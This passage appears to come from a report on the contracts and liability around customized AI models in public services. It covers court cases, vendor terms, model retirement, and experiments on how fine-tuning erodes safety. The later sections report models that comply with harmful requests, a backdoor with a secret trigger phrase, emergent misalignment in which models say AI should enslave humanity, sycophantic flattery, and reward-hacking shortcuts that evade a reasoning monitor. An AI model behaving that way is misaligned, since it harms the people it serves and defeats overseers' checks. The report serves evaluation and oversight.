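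Judge Stephen Smith reasoned that teachers with a protected interest in their jobs must have a fair chance to challenge the grounds for losing them, which they could not do without a way to verify their scores. The union's expert could not reproduce the scores even with more access than any teacher would get. Errors were also hard to correct, because each score depended on other teachers' scores and changing one could alter the rest. Smith did not order SAS to reveal its method. He wrote, in effect, that if a secret algorithm is incompatible with due process, the public body has to give up the policy, while the company can keep its secret.

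The argument is, if anything, stronger for a customized language model that helps decide who receives a benefit. A claimant may not know the system prompt, the documents retrieved or the version used. The same question can produce different answers on different days, and nobody can rerun a model that its developer has retired. An agency that stored the full input, the output and the version would be in a much better position than Houston's school district, though it still could not tell from the log why the model answered as it did.

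Due process protects only life, liberty and property, though property includes some jobs and benefits. A badly drafted discharge letter or a message stuck in a queue would rarely deprive someone of any of these. The agency could also reply that an official made the decision and gave reasons that the claimant could contest. Wisconsin's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in *State v Loomis* (2016), when it let a judge consider a risk score calculated by a secret method because the score did not determine the sentence. How far *Houston* extends would therefore depend on how often officials depart from the model's suggestion in practice.

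Smith's ruling is also weak as precedent. It let one of the teachers' claims go to trial and rejected the others, and the parties settled before trial. Other courts may find his reasoning persuasive, but they don't have to follow it.

### Boyle and the government's specifications

A contractor's best defence in the United States may be that the government told it what to build. *Boyle v United Technologies* (1988) concerned a Marine helicopter that crashed off Virginia, where its co-pilot, David Boyle, drowned. His father argued that the escape hatch was defective because it opened outwards, against the pressure of the water. A jury awarded him $725,000 against the manufacturer.

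By five votes to four, the Supreme Court held that federal law can block such a claim. Congress had protected the government from lawsuits over decisions that involve policy discretion, and choosing the design of military equipment is that kind of decision. If people could sue the contractor over the same design, contractors would refuse to build it or would pass the cost on to the government. The contractor is protected if it can show three things:

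1. The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
2. The equipment conformed to them.
3. The contractor warned the government of dangers that it knew about and the government did not.

Justice William Brennan objected in dissent that Congress had never enacted such a defence and that the Court was inventing it. Lower courts have since disagreed about whether it extends beyond military equipment, although one federal appeals court allowed the maker of an ambulance built to federal specifications to raise it. An integrator working for a veterans' hospital would first have to persuade the court that the defence covers non-military equipment.

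The developer of the base model probably could not use the government contractor defense. In *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp.* (1988), Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for the majority, gave the example of a government that orders a stock helicopter by model number and receives one with an outward-opening hatch. The government has made no decision about the hatch, so the maker remains liable. An agency that rents a standard foundation model has likewise made no decision about its safety training.

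The integrator's chances depend on who designed the feature that caused the harm. For example, the hospital might order the integrator in writing to turn off a filter that blocks notes mentioning self-harm, and insist even after the integrator warns that the assistant may then answer dangerous questions. If a patient is then hurt, the case is close to Boyle. The defence would be much harder to use if the hospital had asked only for "accurate letters", or if the integrator had written the prompt and an official had approved it without reading it closely. The integrator would also have to prove that the assistant conformed to the specifications when the harm occurred, which is difficult when a system's output varies.

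This affects how a hospital should write its requirements. A required score on the hospital's test cases specifies a result and leaves the design to the integrator. If the assistant fails the test, it doesn't meet the specification, and if it passes but still causes harm, the integrator made the design choices behind the harm. If the hospital dictates the wording of the system prompt, the government makes those choices, and an injured patient could lose the claim against the integrator. The patient could still sue the government over a doctor's careless signature, but a claim over the specification itself would face the same protection for policy decisions that Boyle is based on.

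## Vendors' own terms and disputes over limits on use

An integrator that has to compensate an injured patient will want the developer to pay if the base model caused the error. Developers' standard terms make that unlikely. Developers cover copyright claims fairly generously, but they promise almost nothing about how a model behaves and cap most of their liability at a year's fees. US agencies get somewhat better terms.

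### Four contracts compared

OpenAI published a Services Agreement for businesses in May 2025. The current version took effect in January 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a site that records changes to companies' terms. The passages ConductAtlas quotes, on ending the agreement after a cut in service and on indirect damages, match the 2025 text. OpenAI also has an older, undated agreement for US agencies.

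Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, which ConductAtlas dates to June 2025, apply to any business that rents its models. A second document with the same title covers US agencies that buy through the reseller Carahsoft and has annexes from May 2025.

| | Anthropic, standard | Anthropic, US agencies | OpenAI, standard (May 2025) | OpenAI, US agencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promise about the service | None; "as is" | Developed and "intended to operate" in line with model cards; security will not materially decrease | Matches the documentation in all material respects | Same as OpenAI standard |
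| General cap on liability | Fees for the previous 12 months | The reseller's fees for the customer's use over 12 months | Payments over the previous 12 months | Same as OpenAI standard |
| Outside claims the developer covers | Intellectual property | Intellectual property | Intellectual property | Intellectual property |
| What voids that cover | Customer's modifications, data or combinations with other technology | Same as Anthropic standard | Modifications, combinations, customer's content or application | Same, plus breach of the agreement, law or industry standards |
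| Changes | New terms bind 30 days after posting | Usage policy mostly fixed for the current order | Notice if an update materially reduces functionality | Policies mostly fixed at signing |
| Developer's right to end the contract | 30 days' notice, no reason needed | At once for a breach, as far as the law permits | After an uncured breach | After an uncured breach, or to prevent a credible risk of harm or liability |
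| Limits on testing | No reverse engineering | No reverse engineering | No reverse engineering or bypassing of safety measures | No reverse engineering or model extraction |

Google and Microsoft offer similar protection against copyright claims. Google Cloud covers only listed services, which include generally available versions of Gemini, so an integrator that builds on a preview version may not be covered. Since 2023, Microsoft has offered to indemnify customers who keep its required safety measures switched on.

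Standard terms show what a small integrator gets and where a large buyer starts bargaining. The terms that a ministry or big contractor finally agrees to may differ, and the parties often keep them secret. Standard terms also don't show whether developers enforce every restriction, or whether a developer would quietly pay more than its liability cap to keep an important customer.

### Promises about behaviour

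None of the four contracts contains a promise that a model will admit uncertainty, stay within its authority, refuse harmful requests or report its work truthfully. Two of the warranties cover related matters.

Anthropic's warranty to US agencies refers to its model cards, which gives some legal weight to documents that OMB already tells agencies to collect. But the warranty covers only how Anthropic developed the service and what it intended, not the results. If a card reported that a model refused 98% of harmful requests, and the veterans' hospital found that its own assistant refused only 80%, Anthropic could reply that it intended the higher figure. It could also attribute the difference to the integrator's prompt, since the card describes the model before customization.

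OpenAI's warranty is firmer because it covers whether the service conforms to the documentation. Technical documentation mostly tells programmers how to use a service, but an integrator might be able to rely on it where it also describes behaviour, such as how a model ranks a system prompt above a user's message. OpenAI disclaims any promise that the service will meet the customer's requirements or that content will be accurate.

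Both companies make the customer responsible for deciding whether outputs suit the job. Anthropic also requires customers to warn users not to rely on factual statements without checking them. For discharge letters, the job of checking each fact falls to the doctor who signs, and she may never learn that the contract relies on her to do it.

OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, state that the company does not intend its services for diagnosing or treating patients. An assistant that only drafts letters arguably does neither, but that is harder to argue for one that decides whether a report of chest pain can wait. OpenAI does not forbid medical use and sells a version of ChatGPT for healthcare, but it tells professionals using that version not to rely primarily or solely on the output. A trust should ask its integrator whether the developer accepts the use in writing, since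 the developer would first rely on a disclaimer like this to defend itself.

The same document covers OpenAI's newer agents, which can send messages and buy things. It makes the customer responsible for the agents' actions and for giving them clear limits and suitable oversight. The customer is therefore responsible when an agent oversteps its instructions, even if the developer's training caused the failure.

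### Who pays for a bad letter

Suppose the integrator pays the developer £40,000 a year for access to the model. A letter omits that the hospital stopped a patient's blood thinner, and the patient has a serious bleed. The trust settles the claim for £2 million and seeks to recover the money from the integrator. Under the standard terms, the most the integrator could normally recover from the developer is £40,000, or 2% of the loss. It could recover even that only if the developer had breached the contract, which is unlikely when the contract supplies the model "as is". Both developers also exclude indirect losses, and most of what the integrator had to pay might count as indirect.

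The cap binds only the customer, so a patient, who signed nothing, can still sue the developer where the law allows it. Under OpenAI's 2025 agreement, the customer must cover OpenAI's costs from third-party claims related to the customer's application, and the cap does not apply to this duty. The integrator could therefore end up paying for a product liability claim that a patient brings against the developer. Anthropic requires less of its customers, who cover claims about the data they supplied and about uses that break its rules.

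US agencies escape most of this because federal law forbids them to promise money that Congress has not appropriated, as an open-ended indemnity would. Anthropic's agency terms remove the customer's indemnity for federal bodies covered by that law. They also remove the liability cap for death or injury caused by Anthropic's gross negligence or wilful misconduct. The cap would still apply to an ordinary careless mistake in training.

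British customers face an extra obstacle because Anthropic's standard terms send their disputes to a single arbitrator in Dublin, under Irish law. Arbitration is usually private, so if an arbitrator rules on whether a developer is responsible for a model's behaviour, another hospital with the same problem might never learn of the ruling.

### Fine-tuned and configured versions

Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* define a "Fine-Tuned Model" and make the training material the customer's content, but they do not assign responsibility for how the resulting model behaves. That leaves the general terms, which favour the developer because they require the customer to evaluate the outputs and provide only very limited warranties. The model-card warranty for agencies probably offers little protection, because a model fine-tuned on a hospital's letters has no model card of its own.

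OpenAI is more direct about the customized versions of ChatGPT that users can set up without programming. It makes whoever builds one "solely responsible" for its instructions and settings, and for any output based on them. Every answer is based partly on the instructions and partly on OpenAI's training, so this wording could cover almost anything the customized version produces. A ward manager who sets one up to sort messages probably wouldn't realize how much responsibility her employer had taken on.

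Customers who customize a model can also lose their protection against copyright claims. OpenAI's earlier *Business Terms* excluded claims arising from "fine-tuning, customization, or modification" by anyone other than OpenAI. The 2025 agreement shortens this list to "modification". In May 2026, Google similarly renamed its "Fine-Tuned Google Model" a "Modified Google Model" and rewrote the definition, according to Google Cloud's log of changes. The shorter wording may favour integrators, because a system prompt certainly customizes a model but less clearly modifies it.

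OpenAI's 2026 terms withdraw the cover for outputs if the customer disabled or ignored "relevant" filtering or safety features. The filter that blocked Imperial's clinical notes was for violence, which has little to do with copyright, so a team that relaxed a similar filter would probably keep its cover, though it should check first. The condition also gives an integrator one of the few financial reasons in the contracts to keep some safety features on.

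### Sixty days to replace a model

On its *Model deprecations* page, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. Requests to a retired model fail. The company announced five rounds of retirements with fixed dates in 2026, each with 60 to 62 days' notice. It had sometimes given longer notice before, including six months for Claude 2 in 2025 and slightly more for Claude Opus 3.

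The latest retirement notice, of 23 November 2026, gives users of Claude Opus 4.5 until 22 January 2027. A hospital using that model has 60 days, including Christmas, to choose a successor, rerun its test cases, revise its safety case and retrain staff. Buyers can prepare earlier because Anthropic also publishes the earliest date each current model might retire, usually about a year after release. Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, will not retire before 9 November 2027. A trust that signs a three-year contract should expect to change models at least twice and should include the cost of retesting in the price.

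These dates may not apply to a customer that rents the model through a cloud host. Amazon's main model service and the Google-managed version have their own schedules. Anthropic sends its warning emails only to customers on its own interface, and tells cloud customers to check which dates apply to them. In the invented hospital's supply chain, the host may learn the date first, then the integrator, then the trust.

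Google Cloud's 2020 terms, since replaced, promised 12 months' notice before discontinuing a service. Under such terms, Google could keep its model-hosting service running and change the versions of Gemini inside it without having to give that notice, so a buyer needs terms that set a notice period for the named model.

OpenAI's 2025 agreement requires notice of an update only if it "materially reduces" the service's functionality. The customer then has five business days to decide whether to leave, and must give 30 days' notice to do so. Five days is too short for a serious evaluation. The "materially reduces" test also suits alignment properties poorly. An update that makes a model more fluent and more willing to guess would ordinarily count as adding functionality, even though it makes the hospital's letters worse.

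Small technical changes can also affect verification. In October 2026 Anthropic removed the temperature setting from the newest version of its interface. This setting controls how random the choice of each word is, and testers often turn it down to make answers more repeatable. Without it, a hospital needs to run each test case several times to tell a real change in behaviour from random variation.

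Anthropic has committed to preserving retired models' weights for the long term, which could help after an accident. A customer can't rerun a retired model, but the developer could, and a court might order it to. It would then still be possible to compare the original and modified models, a comparison Hacker and Holweg want to use to divide liability.

### Testing the model and publishing the results

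Neither of Anthropic's two contracts expressly bans publishing test results. Each treats a customer's questions and the model's answers as the customer's confidential information, so a hospital could release its 200 test cases and the model's answers if they contained no patient data.

The restrictions that do exist can also apply to honest testers, though they were presumably written with competitors and hackers in mind. OpenAI's customers may not "bypass any protective measures or safety mitigations", which is what a hospital tries to do when it checks whether clever wording can make the assistant state a lethal dose. Anthropic may suspend a standard customer's access if the customer or any of its users breaks the usage policy, and 50 requests for dangerous advice in one evening could look like abuse. A buyer should get written permission before starting this kind of testing.

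OpenAI's 2025 agreement also bars each side from making public statements about their relationship without written permission. This is an ordinary commercial term, but a strict reading would let OpenAI object if a hospital reported that its assistant runs on an OpenAI model and failed a quarter of its tests. British transparency records name the model behind a service, so an integrator that works for government needs an exception to this term. In December 2025, Google clarified its customers' rights to run benchmark tests, which suggests that it had found its older wording unclear.

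A federal agency's right to test under GSA's clause does not override restrictions in the developer's separate contract with the integrator.

### Claude for a dollar

In 2025 GSA began negotiating with technology companies on behalf of the whole federal government through its OneGov programme. That August OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their business products to agencies for $1, and Google offered Gemini for 47 cents per agency. In September Microsoft offered a free year of Copilot to agencies with its most expensive office licence.

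The announcements were mostly about price. The agency contracts that OpenAI and Anthropic had with GSA are the best published guide to the other terms, though a particular OneGov order may differ. These contracts are better for the buyer than the standard versions. Anthropic gives up its right to end the contract without a reason, and both companies must keep performing during a dispute. Most changes to usage rules take effect only with the next order, which protects an agency from suddenly losing a use it depends on. Anthropic's wording on this last point is odd, because an agency that considers a policy update material can ask to negotiate, but a few lines later the agency agrees that such updates are not material.

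An agency that buys through a reseller risks losing access even if it has paid the reseller in full, because Anthropic may suspend or end that access if the reseller fails to pay.

The low price also reduces the developer's liability. If general liability is capped at a year's fees and the fee is $1, the developer is liable for at most $1. GSA's later clause would add little, because it limits decommissioning costs to 25% of the order, or 25 cents. A large agency might have negotiated a higher cap, and it has other ways to press a supplier, such as refusing to renew. But an agency that accepts a nearly free product under these formulas gives up nearly all of its financial remedy, and should at least ask for a cap set at a fixed dollar amount.

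### Anthropic and the Department of War

Usage policies bind governments as well as hospitals, and in early 2026 Anthropic's policy led to a public break with the US government. In July 2025 the company had signed an agreement worth up to $200 million with the Department of Defense, which the administration later renamed the Department of War. Its Claude models ran on classified networks. In January 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to make its AI contracts permit "any lawful use".

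Anthropic accepted most military uses but refused to allow mass surveillance of people in the United States or weapons that select and attack targets with no human involved. Hegseth gave the company until 27 February to drop these exceptions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, declined the day before the deadline. President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth moved to designate the company a supply chain risk, using powers that Congress created to keep adversaries from sabotaging government systems. GSA's proposed ban on refusals, since withdrawn, appeared a week later.

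The department said it had no interest in illegal surveillance and that the law already governed how it uses weapons. It objected to a company setting limits on use, since aircraft manufacturers do not choose their customers' targets. Voters can remove a government, and Congress and the courts can restrain it, but voters do not elect Anthropic's board. Commanders also need software they can rely on in an emergency, without first asking the supplier whether an operation fits its policy.

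Amodei agreed that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. He defended the weapons limit on the grounds that today's models are not reliable enough for the uses it rules out, and that Anthropic would not knowingly supply a product that endangers soldiers and civilians. He argued that surveillance law had not kept up with AI, because the government can legally buy records of people's movements and browsing, and AI can combine them into a picture of anyone's life at a scale that earlier rules were not written to address.

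The two limits deserve different treatment. The developer knows more than the buyer about reliability, and a supplier that warns against an unsafe use is doing what the law normally encourages. The department could answer such a warning by testing a weapon system and showing how often it errs. How much surveillance a democracy should permit is a political question, on which Anthropic's expertise gives it no special authority. Like any seller, it may still refuse the contract, so long as the buyer can go elsewhere. The department could, and it reached an agreement with OpenAI within hours of the deadline.

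The government could therefore always decline to buy from Anthropic, and the lawsuits concerned the further penalties. On 9 March Anthropic sued in California and petitioned the federal appeals court in Washington. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked Trump's order and the designation challenged in her court. She found it likely that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, which would violate the First Amendment, but she left the department free to stop using Claude. On 8 April the Washington court refused to suspend a parallel designation under a different statute while it considered the case. It gave more weight to the military's control over its suppliers during a conflict than to one company's financial losses. Neither decision was final, and neither court was asked to rule on whether "any lawful use" is a sensible contract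 term.

OpenAI agreed to let its models be used for all lawful purposes, but said it would keep control of its own safety measures, run the models only in the cloud and involve its own security-cleared staff. It later added wording to the agreement against domestic surveillance of Americans. A contract can therefore permit a use that the model still declines because of how the developer trained it. The buyer cannot change that training and would have to persuade the developer to do so or switch models.

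A vendor may struggle to enforce a written limit. According to its own terms, Anthropic has no access to what customers do with its models on Amazon's or Google's ordinary cloud platforms, and it would find a classified network even harder to monitor. It would have to rely on the customer to obey. A developer that cares strongly about a limit therefore has good reason to train it into the model. The buyer can find such a limit by testing but cannot see how it works. A hospital should therefore ask for the usage policy and also test whether the model refuses anything its doctors legitimately need, such as a calculation of a toxic dose.

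### Palantir and the NHS

Even strong contract terms are hard to enforce if the buyer can't leave the vendor. The best British example is the NHS Federated Data Platform, which connects hospital records such as those on waiting lists, beds and operating theatres. The NHS is in a similar position to the buyer of a foundation model, although a data platform raises no questions about alignment properties.

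Palantir began its NHS work with a low-priced offer like OneGov's, supplying software for a Covid data store for £1 in March 2020. By that December it had a two-year contract worth about £23 million, and in November 2023 NHS England chose a group led by Palantir for the Federated Data Platform, at up to £330 million over seven years. Other bidders competed for that last contract, and Palantir may have won on merit, but it had also spent three years learning the NHS's data and showing officials what its product could do.

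NHS England published the contract with 417 of its 586 pages blacked out, by the Good Law Project's count. NHS England holds the full text and keeps its legal rights, but the redactions make it harder for others to press it to use them. A hospital that finds the platform slow cannot look up the service level it was promised, and an MP who does not know a penalty exists cannot ask why officials never claimed it. Other public buyers cannot copy the redacted terms when they negotiate with the same supplier.

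NHS England's bargaining power should be greatest in 2027, when the contract has a break point. How great depends on how hard it would be to leave. NHS England keeps control of the data, but Palantir owns the software, and hospitals have built daily routines on it. Switching would mean rebuilding the connections to each hospital's systems, retraining staff and running two platforms side by side for a time. If both sides know that this would take two years, a threat to leave in six months will not persuade Palantir to improve its terms.

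A trust's letter-drafting assistant should be easier to move, because a prompt and a set of test cases can be transferred to another developer's model in days. Proving that the new combination behaves as well as the old one takes longer. A trust can use a break clause if it owns its prompts and test cases and has already run them on a rival model. If it left both with the integrator, it would have to start again from its original requirement.

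## Experiments on how customization changes a model's behaviour

Fine-tuning a model on harmless material can make it more likely to answer dangerous requests, and training it on bad advice in one subject can make it misbehave in others. Researchers find such effects by asking a model the same questions before and after fine-tuning. The effects range from large to undetectable, depending on the model, the training data and how the questions are asked.

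### Harmless training data

Qi, Zeng and colleagues drew attention to the problem in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023). They tested Llama-2-7b-Chat, a small open model from Meta, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI let customers fine-tune online. They used 330 requests that the two companies' usage policies prohibit, 30 in each of 11 categories such as malware and fraud. GPT-4 scored every answer from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. The figures below give the share of answers that scored 5 before and after one pass through an ordinary training set, with the same system prompt.

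| Model | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca (general instructions) | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly (general instructions) | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct (questions about images) | 0% | 18.8% |

For Llama trained on Alpaca, harmful answers rose from 1 in 330 to 53 in 330. Qi and colleagues suggest that the new material may overwrite some of what the model learned in safety training, or that examples that always reward a helpful answer may weaken its tendency to refuse. Training that adjusted the model more sharply at each step generally did more damage to safety. Safety also weakened more consistently in some categories, including malware and fraud, so a test confined to one kind of request could miss most of the change.

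Both models are long out of date, but the effect also occurs in others. *SafeTune* (2026), which describes a software library for repairing fine-tuned models, lists replications across several families of open models. In *Unforgotten Safety* (2025), Llama 2 and Mistral models became less safe after training on mathematics problems, sentiment labels and code.

In *Lost in Refusal* (November 2026), Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham took more care over measurement than most researchers. They fine-tuned Tiny Aya Global, an open multilingual model with 3.35 billion parameters, on 600 harmless instructions in each of English, Korean and Chinese. They repeated the training three times and put 291 harmful requests to the model in each language. An automatic classifier flagged 5.2% of the Korean answers before fine-tuning and 17.9% afterwards, but detected no change in English. The Korean rise was about as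 large when they left Korean out of the training data.

This matters to a hospital whose patients write in several languages, because the integrator could test the assistant in English, find no problem and wrongly assume the same for patients who write in other languages. Even in English, the model refused about 5 percentage points fewer of the harmful requests, although the classifier did not find more harm in its answers.

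Nikkumbh and colleagues also compared the classifier's judgments with those of three native Korean speakers from outside the team, who read answers without knowing which model had produced them. Each reader found a rise, but it was only about 40% to 75% as large as the rise the classifier found. The classifier also flagged more answers to harmless questions than before, which suggests that it was reacting partly to a new style of writing. Other experiments that rely on an automatic judge may overstate their results in the same way.

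In a second test, the same team trained the model to summarise news articles in one sentence, the task in these experiments closest to drafting letters. Its summaries improved by 8 points on a standard measure of overlap with reference summaries, partly because it learned the right length. But the share of flagged Korean answers also rose by 4.5 points, which a buyer who scored only the summaries would have missed.

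Tests of general ability can also fail to reveal a loss of safety. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports that, after fine-tuning on harmless data, one model that takes spoken input complied with harmful requests 53 percentage points more often, while its score on a reasoning test fell by only 5 points.

### Medical fine-tuning

Results for medical models are mixed, perhaps because teams train different models with different recipes. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) compares Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, with a version of the same design and size that had extra training on medical text. The medical version did worse on every safety measure in the study. It handled contradictions less well and showed more demographic bias. Poor handling of contradictions could be a more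 serious fault for a hospital than an occasional failure to refuse, because patient notes may list a drug on one page and record on the next that it was stopped.

The comparison covers only one pair of models. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) tests more models, in the setting of a robot that attends to patients, and finds no significant overall safety benefit from medical fine-tuning. Models from the UltraMedical family became safer, those from Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe became less safe, and the effect in Google's MedGemma depended on the model's size. The UltraMedical result suggests that medical training can preserve safety if developers take care. But a trust could not tell from the label "medical" whether a product was safer or less safe than the general model it was built on.

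### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

In 2025, Betley, Warncke and colleagues reported that fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o to write computer code with security holes also made it behave badly on subjects unrelated to code. They called this effect emergent misalignment and published the work in *Nature* in January 2026 as *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. According to a press summary from Nature Asia, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers to a selected set of unrelated questions about 20% of the time, while the original model never did. Some answers asserted that AI should enslave humanity, and others recommended violence. Nature Asia also reports that the effect appeared in several models, including one of Alibaba's.

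*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) recounts a control condition that helps explain this. When the training examples presented the same insecure code as educational, the effect was small, so the flawed code cannot have been the whole cause. A plausible explanation is that the model learned from the original examples what sort of assistant hands over dangerous code without a warning, and then behaved like that assistant elsewhere.

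In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) extended the experiment to subjects closer to public services. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and personal finance. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on correct, obviously wrong or subtly wrong answers, and tested each version on 44 prompts. Wrong advice in any field produced broad misalignment. For example, a model trained on bad car maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. Correct advice produced no such effect, including in health and law. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones, and a person checking the training data is more likely to miss them.

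Wang and colleagues then mixed good and bad health advice. Mild misalignment appeared once 25% of the answers were subtly wrong, although they warn that this is not a safe lower limit. A pattern of internal activity that they associate with a "toxic persona" had already strengthened at 5%, when behavioural tests still detected no misalignment. An integrator that rents a sealed model cannot measure this pattern, because doing so requires access to the model's internals.

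Other replications found effects of very different sizes. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) used OLMo 3 7B, an open research model. More than 95% of its answers were aligned before training on wrong advice, and more than 40% were misaligned afterwards. Kaplan describes an experiment by Dickson in which nine open models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers in only 0.68% of cases, compared with 0.07% without the training. The rate doubled when the prompt required an answer in a structured data format. Hospital software often requires such a format, so the integrator should test the assistant in the format the software uses.

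*Activation Oracles* (2025) gives the best example of customization having almost no effect on a model's wider behaviour. Of six models trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports, only one became significantly misaligned, with a misalignment rate of 18%. Ordinary chat data in the training mix suppressed misalignment in the other five.

How far these findings apply to a hospital's old letters depends partly on whether training on text written by people has the same effects as training on text that a machine generated for an experiment. The evidence is mixed. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, trained models on web documents full of villains and domination. These documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but artificial questions and answers made from the same content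 did. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, used real answers to chemistry questions from an online forum. Even the most upvoted answers caused some broad misalignment, and the most downvoted caused more. The question-and-answer form may therefore matter more than who wrote the text, and a fine-tuning set that pairs each patient's notes with the finished letter has a similar form.

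The hospital's assistant is probably less likely to turn malicious than to pick up any habit its doctors had of passing over missing information. A test for malicious answers would not reveal that habit. The 5,000 letters would come from doctors trying to help, and GPT-4o stayed aligned after training on correct health advice.

Asking a customized model about itself cannot replace testing its behaviour. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned a Qwen model on six kinds of harmful data. Some of the resulting models described themselves as misaligned, but others gave harmful answers while identifying themselves as aligned AI systems.

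### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to mix examples of good refusals into the training data. Qi and colleagues tried this when fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on the Alpaca dataset, which on its own raised the rate of harmful answers from 5.5% to 31.8%. The rate was 21.8% with 250 safety examples, 19.7% with 500, and 22.1% with 1,000. Mixing therefore reversed less than half of the increase, and adding more examples did not help much.

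Nikkumbh and colleagues compared SafeGrad, a method that adjusts each training step so that it conflicts less with the model's existing refusals, with mixing refusals into the training data. SafeGrad removed about two-thirds of the rise in flagged Korean answers. Mixing in five copies of a few dozen refusals removed more of the rise, but also made the model refuse more harmless requests. After a repair like this, a hospital needs to test again whether the model answers legitimate requests, such as a doctor's question about a toxic dose.

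Emergent misalignment looks easier to reverse. Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o model that had learned to write insecure code and trained it on about 120 examples of secure code, which reduced misaligned answers to 0.1%. Training it on correct health advice instead reduced them to 0.5%, but left the model more likely to write insecure code than training on secure code did.

Deliberate sabotage is harder to detect. Qi and colleagues trained a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo to misbehave only when a request contained a secret phrase. The model gave the most harmful kind of answer to 63.3% of test requests with the phrase but 4.2% without it, which is close to the original model's 1.8%. A test set cannot rule out a trigger that the testers don't know about, so the trust also needs to know who supplied the training data and who could alter it.

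### Prompts, documents and cheaper settings

Experiments on fine-tuning cannot settle what happens when an integrator changes only the text that goes into a model. Qi and colleagues provide some evidence on this, although they did not design their study to measure it. They used a different system prompt with each training set, and the unmodified GPT-3.5 Turbo gave the most harmful kind of answer to 1.8%, 4.5% or 5.5% of the same 330 requests. They attribute these differences to the prompts. The gaps are small, but the highest rate is three times the lowest.

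OpenAI's experience in April 2025 is stronger evidence that prompts affect a model's behaviour. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that after an update made ChatGPT flatter its users, engineers reduced much of the harm by rewriting the system prompt, before they had replaced the model. A careless edit of a few sentences could presumably also bring out unwanted behaviour.

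Testing how retrieved documents affect behaviour requires keeping the model and prompt fixed and changing only the documents. OpenAI's account gives weak evidence from a similar feature, ChatGPT's memory, which adds stored information about the user to a conversation. Memory made the flattery worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly. A hospital can test the effect of documents more directly by running the same cases through the assistant with and without a new source of records.

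Compression means storing a model's numbers at lower precision so that it costs less to run. Kaplan first developed his measuring method to find out whether compression reduces the quality of a model's output. A hospital also needs to know whether compression changes what a model refuses to do, since the audio models kept most of their reasoning ability but lost many of their refusals. A host that compresses a model should therefore expect questions about both quality and refusals.

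Another way to save money is to shorten or switch off the reasoning that many models write before they answer. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason first, and Llama 3.1 8B, which doesn't, on medical advice and varied the share that was subtly harmful. Llama's behaviour worsened steadily as the harmful share rose. With reasoning on, Qwen's answers were indistinguishable from those of a model trained only on correct advice, even when three-quarters of its training data was harmful. A difference became visible at 90%. When Kaplan switched the reasoning off, the same model's behaviour also worsened steadily as the harmful share rose.

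An assistant could therefore pass an integrator's tests with reasoning on, then show a fault that had been there since fine-tuning when the integrator later turns reasoning off to save money. Kaplan's models are small, and he deliberately caused the damage. Still, testing both settings takes little effort compared with dealing with the difference once the assistant is in use on a ward.

### When the developer changes the model

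The flattery began with an update that OpenAI made to its own model, GPT-4o, and released in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025. ChatGPT then had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning that its answers tended to please users. Besides flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

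OpenAI combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when it tested them separately. One of them rewarded the model for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. The company thinks the combined changes weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. This is a good reason to distrust a supplier who tests several small changes only one at a time and then releases them together.

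Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests gave good results, and a small group of users liked the new version. Some expert testers thought it felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it. None of the tests it used to make that decision measured sycophancy. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. It later called the decision to launch a mistake and concluded that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch". It had not announced the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle.

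The update affected ChatGPT, so a hospital that rented a fixed, dated version of GPT-4o might have noticed nothing. But OpenAI can point some model names at newer versions. Kaplan cites an experiment in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 under such a name twice, two months apart, and found that the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. A duty to give notice of material changes helps only if the developer recognises that a change is material, which OpenAI failed to do in April 2025.

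Google has described a subtler problem, in which training hides a fault. Models rewarded for completing tasks sometimes learn shortcuts that earn the reward without doing the work, such as writing code that passes a test but doesn't solve the problem. The written reasoning of many models describes these shortcuts, so a monitor can catch them. In October 2026, alongside the post *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), Google published figures from a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts had accidentally applied to that reasoning too.

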